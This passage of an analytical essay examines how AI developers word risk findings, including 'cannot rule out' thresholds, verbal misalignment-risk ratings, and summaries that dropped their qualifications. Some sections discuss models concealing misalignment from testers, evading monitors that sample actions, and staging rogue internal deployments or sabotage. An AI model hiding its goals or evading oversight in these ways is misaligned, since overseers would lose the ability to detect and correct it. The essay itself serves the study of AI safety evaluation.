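Developers also use the phrase to describe the limits of a single test, where it doesn't decide the overall finding. In the Deep Think card, Google writes that one set of hacking exercises "cannot rule out" significant help to human attackers, because the exercises don't cover every phase of an attack. Google used a second set to cover skills such as reconnaissance and staying hidden, and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Deep Think had passed the alert threshold for both weapons and hacking, but Google's finding was "more evaluation needed" for weapons and "not reached" for hacking.

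Google uses the phrase to define its first critical level for deceptive alignment. A model reaches that level if it is so good at stealth and at understanding its own situation that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". So when Google says that Deep Think has not reached the level, it is claiming that it can rule out this danger.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups create novel chemical or biological weapons, and it rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". This uncertainty led to no immediate change, and the only response Anthropic listed was continued monitoring of capabilities. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a note on another 2026 document, describes a similar case at Google. The model had reached the alert threshold for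 hacking but not the critical level, and the existing safeguards stayed in place.

Recording such doubts is still useful, because readers learn how much confidence to place in a negative determination. But a company that admits to being unsure has not necessarily become more cautious. To judge whether it has, readers need to know what it would have done without the doubt.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

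When it released Opus 4, Anthropic was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It didn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on laboratory skill, and its tests used safer tasks in place of dangerous ones.

By then Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and no longer asked the question separately for each leading model.

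The cheaper tests could no longer have supported a rule-out. Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks that Anthropic used, and it scored 0.912 on a long virology task, above the ASL-3 cut-off of 0.8. Of the tests with numerical scores in Anthropic's summary, only the uplift trial still had a top result on the safe side of its cut-off, and that result was from 2025, for Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 and now reserves this expensive test for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections.

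Anthropic instead shifted to trying to rule out the next level, ASL-4. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the update to Opus 4, has a section of ASL-4 rule-out tests and lists the ASL-3 tests as additional.

OpenAI's wording changed over time. OpenAI repeated the sentence about "definitive evidence" almost word for word for GPT-5's reasoning model. In July 2026 it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High, and by November it had determined that both GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold in biology and chemistry. The change doesn't show whether OpenAI had obtained the definitive evidence it lacked in 2025 or had stopped requiring it.

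OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than a month for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. In that case, "cannot rule out" meant that testing was unfinished. For Opus 4, more of the same tests would not have removed the main doubts, so the phrase could have remained true indefinitely.

### The burden of proof

How a company responds to an unanswered question depends on where its policy places the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Opus 4, required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

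To show this, Anthropic had to map the most likely and consequential threats and provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, and forecast how much further training and elicitation might improve those results. Anthropic said in a footnote that it expected a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

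In its announcement about Opus 4, Anthropic said its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". This wording makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because according to the same announcement, the policy required stronger protections for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

Such a rule becomes more demanding as tests saturate, because it requires stronger safeguards even for a model that is harmless but hard to test. If the company can't provide those safeguards, it has to restrict the model. This could have become a problem at the next level, ASL-4. In 2025 Anthropic "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 Standard, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the policy did not publicly define ASL-4. The objection is partly right. Version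 2.2 of the policy described the weapons capability that would require ASL-4, so Anthropic had something to test for, but it left the protections for a future update.

Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. One of its reasons, according to AI News, was growing uncertainty about when models cross dangerous thresholds. Anthropic's policy also describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

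Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, imposes several duties only after a positive finding, so they don't apply when Anthropic can't tell. Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model in internal use could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. It must obtain an outside review if the public risk report is heavily redacted and Anthropic "concludes" that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

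The policy still states that a developer should make a "strong argument" for safety, but as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic would also judge its own argument. He would have preferred fixed levels because they forced the company to keep its promises or admit it had broken them.

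The burden has shifted only in part. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, whether or not it makes a new finding about ordinary biological weapons. It also has to explain in every risk report why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. But in 2025 Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards when it couldn't answer a question about a threshold, and now it may only have to discuss the question.

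### Evasion and exaggeration

One objection to "cannot rule out" is that it lets a developer avoid a positive finding. The developer can take credit for caution without announcing that it sells a dangerous product, and can put off the question indefinitely. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 gives this objection some support, since the company called its decision provisional and had still not settled the question nine months later.

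The reply is that the delay does little harm if the safeguards are the same either way. Another uplift trial would have been expensive, and a positive result would not have changed the safeguards on Opus 4. Requiring a positive finding before applying them could even have been worse, because it would have given the company a reason to test badly.

This reply works for a policy like Version 2.2. It is much less convincing when important duties depend on the words "determine" or "conclude", because a developer can then avoid those duties by remaining unsure. A positive finding is also useful outside the company, since governments and other developers may need to know that such models exist. A developer could answer most of this objection by stating what evidence would settle the question and when it expects to have it.

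Other critics think that taking precautions on weak evidence exaggerates the danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision on Opus 4. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak acknowledging that some people doubt biological risk is real and think models only provide information that a search would find. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, and one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from them.

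However, a developer doesn't have to believe a danger is probable to take precautions against it. In a social media thread that Fortune (2025) quotes, Barak wrote that "we can't say for sure" whether ChatGPT agent could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Both positions make sense if the possible harm is much greater than the burden of the safeguards.

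Suppose that, if Heron meets the threshold, safeguards would prevent an expected harm 200 times as large as the burden they impose. The safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that Heron meets the threshold is above 0.5%. The company should adopt them whether that chance is 2% or 97%, so adopting them is not evidence that the danger is likely. A reader who treats "High" as a finding about the model will overstate the danger, and OpenAI makes this mistake easier by using the same label for a precaution and for a positive determination.

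The argument has limits. If the safeguards impose a burden of ten units, they are worthwhile only when the chance is above 5%. They would then be justified in the version where eighteen of twenty novices succeeded but not in the version where all sixty failed, even though "cannot rule out" would be true in both.

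## "Very low but not negligible": risk ratings given in words

Whether safeguards are worth their burden depends on how likely the harm is, and developers usually express that likelihood in words. Anthropic has repeatedly done this for the risk that a model acting on its own will tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions and make a later disaster more likely.

| Date of report | Main models assessed | Rating |
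|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The October rating came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they called it a "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it had reached a level fixed in advance. "Very low" was therefore not defined by a preset threshold. METR and an internal team both endorsed the rating, though they doubted parts of the argument.

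Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 4 relied heavily on the model's incompetence. Anthropic noted that it often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong. Such a model would probably bungle a complicated plot and be noticed. By February, Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not fully reliably, and Anthropic described its risk in the same words. Readers couldn't tell whether the risk had stayed the same or risen within the range that "very low" covers.

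In April, Anthropic said that the risk had risen, but it did not change the label. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the company's best-aligned model so far, but also as much more capable and used more independently. The risk also rose because good experience with earlier models was weaker evidence after an unusually large jump in capability, and because Anthropic had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security.

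The forecast that accompanied the rating did change. On April 7, Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". Three days later, it claimed only a path to "significant improvement" on at least the kinds of misalignment it had identified in Mythos Preview.

The ratings also cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic considered contributions to "catastrophic outcomes" and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, it considered "significantly harmful outcomes" and excluded honest mistakes. Including less severe outcomes broadens what the rating covers, while excluding honest mistakes narrows it, so identical ratings would not have meant quite the same thing.

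Anthropic changed its risk rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It concluded from its claims that the risk was very low, but chose "low" because its overall uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's view that the arguments "likely still support a designation of" very low.

It can be right to raise a rating for this reason. Suppose Heron's makers have an argument that the risk of disaster is 0.1%, and they are 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, they think the risk is 5%. Their overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. After some embarrassing incidents, their confidence in the argument drops to 90%, and the same calculation gives 0.59%. Their estimate has roughly quadrupled, although they still think the argument is probably right.

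According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, but the disclosure about the filters was more serious.

### How the August argument fits together

Anthropic's earlier reports combined their evidence by judgement. In February, Anthropic listed eight pathways to catastrophe and graded the factors that made each one less likely as strong, moderate or weak. For the pathway in which a model sets up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, it graded the model's lack of inclination as moderate and the company's monitoring as weak, and it listed no other moderate or strong factor. A moderate factor and a weak one may be enough to make the risk very low, but nobody can tell that from the grades. In April, Anthropic separated the chance that a model would attempt something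 harmful from the chance that the attempt would succeed.

The August report goes further and defines the risk as a sum. The total is the expected catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned behaviour of the models it covers. Anthropic divides this into harm through eight listed pathways, harm through pathways it has not listed, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It then splits the first part by type of misalignment:

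covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of situations, so testers should have a good chance of seeing it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs in conditions narrow enough for them to miss. Each of the three terms is itself a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

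Anthropic supports its rating with eight numbered claims.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Part of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the other claims |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Known |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | Unknown pervasive |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is "low" | Unknown context-dependent |
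| 5 | Safeguards are "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm | Known and context-dependent |
| 6 | Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm | Unknown pervasive |
| 7 | The threat modelling is "sufficient" | Pathways not listed |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low" | Engineered |

The three terms of the covered risk are small for different reasons. Anthropic has seen the known misalignment occur, so that term is small only if the harm is limited and the safeguards work. Anthropic argues that this misbehaviour mostly served the assigned task, but when it published the report it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's attack during UK AISI's testing.

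Nearly all the reassurance about unknown pervasive misalignment comes from Claim 3. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much harm such misalignment would do, and it is only modestly confident of containing it. Mowshowitz rejects even "somewhat likely", because nobody has had reason to mitigate pervasive misalignment that hasn't been detected.

Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four sub-claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments in training models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these particular models, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment. From these it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

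Multiplying these four probabilities would be a mistake, because they all concern the same event. Each is a separate reason to doubt that it has happened. Suppose each reason alone would lower someone's estimate from 50% to 30%. Together, the four would lower it to about 3% if they are independent, but only to 30% if they all rely on the same evidence.

The actual sub-claims are somewhere between these extremes. The argument from earlier models holds only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, which it might not have if the models could hide it. The alignment assessment has the same weakness, so both depend on Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for evaluating and controlling them). As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

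Claim 8 causes a different problem, because a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. If the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low", the total can't be "very low". Mowshowitz concludes that Claim 8 already sets the rating at "low" or higher, so it is hard to see how the arguments could still have supported "very low". Anthropic could reply that it used Claim 8 to justify focusing on accidental misalignment and that its rating covers only that kind, but its definition of the total includes engineered misalignment.

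Mowshowitz agrees that the risk is at least "low" and is inclined to call it "medium". He knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so he and Anthropic might disagree about the danger, the meaning of the words, or both.

### Two scales with numbers

Other institutions have tried to prevent this confusion by assigning a range of probabilities to each approved expression of likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies, does this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does too.

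| Expression | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

The ranges on the intelligence scale don't overlap, whereas the IPCC's are nested, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Neither scale includes "somewhat unlikely" or defines a "low" risk, which depends on both the probability of harm and its size.

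On the intelligence scale, Claim 1 would leave a 20–45% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 would leave a 5–20% chance of severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. If "somewhat likely" means the safeguards have about a 60% chance of mitigating such misalignment, there would be a 2–8% chance that it exists and the safeguards fail against it. Few people would call that very low for a possible catastrophe. Anthropic presumably had smaller probabilities in mind, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

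Both institutions also distinguish likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Using this distinction, Anthropic could have written in August that the risk was still very low but that it was less confident than before. Instead, it adjusted the rating to account for its lower confidence, which made the rating a better guide to the expected harm but made it harder to see what had changed.

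### How readers interpret the words

People can agree on a phrase without agreeing on what it means. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

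A published scale doesn't solve the problem if readers have to look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the intelligence scale on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). Without any guidance, participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside the expression, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Giving people a link to the full table, or a note that appeared when they hovered over the expression, did not help substantially.

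In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries also generally took the IPCC's expressions to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Including numbers in the text reduced the error. If people read risk reports the same way, many will take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the developer intends, and a glossary at the back probably wouldn't correct them.

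### Multiplying three claims

Suppose Heron's makers argue that a disaster requires three things: Heron has a harmful goal, their testers miss it, and their monitoring then fails to stop Heron. They consider the first very unlikely and the other two unlikely.

| Step | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Heron has a harmful goal | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Testers miss it | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Monitoring fails | 20–45% | 0–33% |
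| All three | 0.2–4% | 0–1.1% |

On the intelligence scale, the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 0.2% (one in 500) to 4% (one in 25), about a twentyfold range. The IPCC scale gives a lower maximum but no useful minimum. If the company doesn't name its scale, a reader has to allow for anything from zero to 4%, even though every word in the argument has a published definition.

This calculation also assumes that each probability is estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. The third figure has to be the chance that monitoring fails against a model that has a harmful goal and has already fooled the testers. If the company instead assessed each step separately, multiplying the figures gives the right result only if the steps are independent.

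Testing and monitoring probably don't fail independently, because a model that can fool a tester may also be able to fool a monitor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Heron is so good at concealment that both would fail, and that otherwise each fails 10% of the time, independently. Each then has a 28% chance of failing, which is "unlikely" on both scales. The chance that both fail is about 21%, not the 8% you would get by multiplying 28% by 28%. If there is a 10% chance that Heron has a harmful goal, the risk of disaster is about 2.1%, not 0.8%.

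The error can be larger if the company has assessed each step only separately. The chance of all three could then be as high as that of the least likely step, which is up to 20% on the intelligence scale and 10% on the IPCC's. Claim 1 is important in Anthropic's argument for the same reason, since strong covert capabilities would weaken several defences at once.

### Words or numbers

In the pilot report, Anthropic said it used words mainly because it did not think the pathways to catastrophe were "sufficiently well understood for us to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there is no base rate. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can estimate the rate of catastrophic failures from the failure records of components, and US guidance treats such a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours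 or less. If Anthropic had published a 0.3% chance of disaster, many readers would have taken it for a similar kind of measurement.

Words can also express a team's knowledge more accurately than numbers. In April, Anthropic had reasons to think that Mythos Preview was riskier than earlier models, even if it couldn't say by how much. The wording "higher than for previous models" let Anthropic make that comparison without inventing two figures.

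A range of numbers can show the imprecision that words hide. A team whose members disagree could publish their lowest and highest estimates. If these ran from 0.01% to 3%, readers would learn that the risk might be small and that the team did not know its size. They could also check whether precautions would be worthwhile across the whole range. In April, Anthropic gave a number for the severity of the harm when it said that the "very large increase" in later danger that concerned it could be, for example, a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It gave no figure for how likely its models were to cause such a rise.

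Numbers are easiest to justify for the parts of an argument about frequent events. Anthropic argues in Claim 5 that a model would usually need several attempts to do serious harm inside the company, and that its monitoring would probably catch at least one. According to Mowshowitz, one of its monitors examines a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions from the most common coding tools. If that monitor recognised half of the harmful attempts it examined, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching each attempt, a 49% chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts, and a 74% chance of catching at least one of ten. Other monitors would raise these figures, and a model that could predict which actions go unexamined would lower them. A critic could dispute the number of attempts or the rate of recognition, which are more specific targets than the phrase "likely to be mitigated".

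A developer can also check some numerical estimates against later events. For example, it could estimate the chance that, within six months, it will discover an incident of a defined severity that its tests had not predicted. One such incident wouldn't prove a 5% estimate wrong, but several in a row would show that the developer was overconfident. When Anthropic's pre-release audits failed to warn of the break-ins, nobody could say how inaccurate its forecasts had been, because it had given no probability for such a failure.

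The case for using numbers is strong for the individual claims but weaker for the final rating. A developer that gave approximate ranges for its claims could still express the final rating in words, and readers would at least know roughly what it was based on.

### What other organisations rate

OpenAI used to rate a model's overall risk by taking its highest rating in any category. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model "medium" because it was borderline medium for persuasion. That rule was clear, but it could not show whether several medium risks were worse than one. Since 2025, OpenAI has instead stated whether a model reaches its High or Critical threshold in each category. These thresholds refer to capability before safeguards, so GPT-6 Astra, with Critical capability in cybersecurity, is not necessarily more dangerous than Mythos 5, with "low" misalignment risk.

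Google doesn't combine its findings into one word either. It reports on each danger separately, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This avoids a vague overall rating, but readers have to estimate for themselves how likely serious harm is.

METR described a scenario instead of rating the risk. It found that AI agents could "plausibly" start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. "Plausibly" is no more exact than "low", and METR gave no probability that an agent would try. But readers can see that the reassurance depended on agents being unable to make a rogue deployment highly robust.

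## Findings that lost their qualifications before publication

Before the public reads about a test result, someone has usually condensed the testers' account for a system card or risk report, and someone else may have condensed it again for a launch post or news story.

A summary can drop the test conditions, as the published sentence about Heron did. It can also omit a known limit of the test or a range, such as an error margin or the distance between a result and a threshold. Or it can count an answer that nobody obtained as if it were a result.

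Outsiders usually need to have seen the fuller version of a finding to document that its qualifications were dropped before publication. The clearest cases concern Anthropic, partly because it has shown METR private material and let METR write about it. These cases don't show that Anthropic summarises its findings less carefully than companies whose private documents no outsider has read.

### The survey of sixteen employees

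In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but its tests had become too easy to settle this. Anthropic reported that the model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. In another, the model scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the limit Anthropic had set for ruling out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic estimated from its charts that its models were improving at a steady pace, but had low confidence in that estimate.

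The remaining evidence was a staff survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, identifies the survey as the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

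Eleven people chose that answer and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted the five again, then wrote in the model's system card that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR considered it accurate to say that one participant "did not directly answer the question" and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%.

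The published sentence may still have been true, since the sixteenth person may not have believed that the model met the threshold, but Anthropic didn't have that person's answer. The formula for clean trials gives an idea of how much one answer could matter. If nobody in a random sample of sixteen holds a belief, up to 17% of all staff might still hold it, and the upper bound rises to 26% if one person does. Anthropic didn't choose its sample at random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the missing answer made a moderate difference.

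The answer options were a bigger problem, because "unlikely" covered any probability below 50%. If all sixteen people had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher by May, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could accurately have written that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Yet Anthropic relied on the survey to rate the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It did mention the cut-off in its description of the question, in the same table as the result, so an attentive reader could have noticed the gap. METR recommended adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as under 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

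Anthropic's risk report omitted two other details. Anthropic had disclosed the five different initial answers in the system card but left them out of its summary in the report. The survey question was also about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out the word "modest". An employee might well doubt that modest changes would be enough and still expect a major engineering effort to succeed. METR considered the missing word a minor issue that slightly overstated the result. It expected Anthropic to restore the word and disclose the missing answer, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

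METR also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. The title referred to ASL-4, the next level of Anthropic's safety standards, and the opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could tell what the company expected.

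The follow-up was one-sided because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose four of sixteen employees think a model meets the threshold, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. One of the four then answers no and three of the other twelve answer yes, which makes six yes answers. If the company contacts only those six, it will find the three mistaken yes answers but miss the mistaken no, and will report that three employees think the model meets the threshold instead of four. METR had no reason to think that the real conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

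Even a perfectly worded survey might not have been a good guide. METR's own controlled trials with programmers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their productivity. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge how well it would perform with better tools. Anthropic disclosed that the answers were based partly on experience with versions of Opus 4.6 before the final one. It also published the full range of the respondents' productivity estimates, from a 30% improvement to a 700% one. Colleagues who disagree that much about what a model does for them now are unlikely to predict reliably what it could do in three months.

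They said that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to decide what to prioritise. These comments were more useful than the count because a critic can check whether a later model still has those weaknesses.

The summary table at the front of the risk report also left out that the evidence for one of its conclusions was weakening. In the table, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. Nearly fifty pages later, it made a similar claim but added that this was "getting harder to demonstrate" with concrete evaluations.

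METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report, but by May it had other evidence. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. The public had also been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. This is another null result, but a fairly informative one, because people would probably notice if a widely available model took over a scientific field. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how employees used it. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, even though its survey couldn't support it.

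### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also objected to Anthropic's argument in the February report that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. AI could greatly accelerate progress well before that point, for instance by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough.

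By August, Anthropic was directly assessing how much AI was accelerating progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company would become concerned at "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

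METR also read a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR published two documents about this on November 5. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models as of July 15, the last day included in the August report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a broader study of how fast the company was improving its models by the autumn. In the same week, Anthropic mentioned the threshold in a filing for its stock-market listing. On November 6, Ajeya Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy in *AI is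 dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

| Document | Time it describes | Had the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Mid-July | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report | Mid-July | Probably not, but "it seems plausible" |
| METR's review | Mid-July | "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold |
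| METR's assessment | October | Likely around double, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's filing | Early November | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| Cotra's post | October | The threshold "has already been crossed", on her reading |

Both versions of Anthropic's report describe the same moment, so a change in the facts can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic privately thought it had probably not reached a factor of two but might have, yet its public sentence said without qualification that it had not. If its central estimate was 1.95 and it saw a 60% chance that the true figure was below that, the chance that the true figure was at least two would be a little under 40%. That is too high to justify the unqualified statement.

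Anthropic's public sentence said the acceleration was less than two, but it dropped a range that showed the estimate was almost at that threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic expressed doubt about its public finding. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before, and Axios reported the same doubt. Readers of the public report could therefore tell that the company was unsure, but not that its best estimate was so close to the threshold.

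Under Anthropic's current policy, a finding that models have crossed the threshold can trigger an outside review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but they disagreed about whether the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

METR's October estimate isn't direct evidence against a statement about July, because the pace may have increased in between. The estimate is also heavily qualified. Most of the METR team thought that the models' performance on well-specified tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

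Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

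The estimated speedup also depends on which models are included. In an earlier system card for one of its Haiku models, Anthropic estimated a speedup of about 1.7 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added recent models that Anthropic used only internally. In its card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. This careful wording left open whether the pace had doubled.

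### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra describes two conditions in Anthropic's policy. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs, plausibly caused the increase. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra concluded that both conditions appeared to be met.

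This reading is reasonable, but others are possible. METR compared the recent pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, the policy's comparison would give a figure below two.

How much of the increase AI must account for is also open to interpretation. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic would then be short of the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling, but would have reached it if AI only has to be the main cause. With an estimate this close to two, "may imminently meet" and "has already been crossed" can both be defended on the same evidence.

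Researchers' productivity is also easy to confuse with the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, progress could be only twice as fast.

Cotra's argument for this starts from the fact that AI models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. That takes more than three times the labour, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments are equally important, the labour required grows with the square of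 the rate at which methods improve, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. The figure rises as the easier ideas run out.

A headline that AI makes Anthropic's researchers twelve times as fast could therefore be true alongside a report that the company's research is not yet twice as fast. Unless a summary specifies what has accelerated, readers may compare the two numbers and conclude that one must be wrong.

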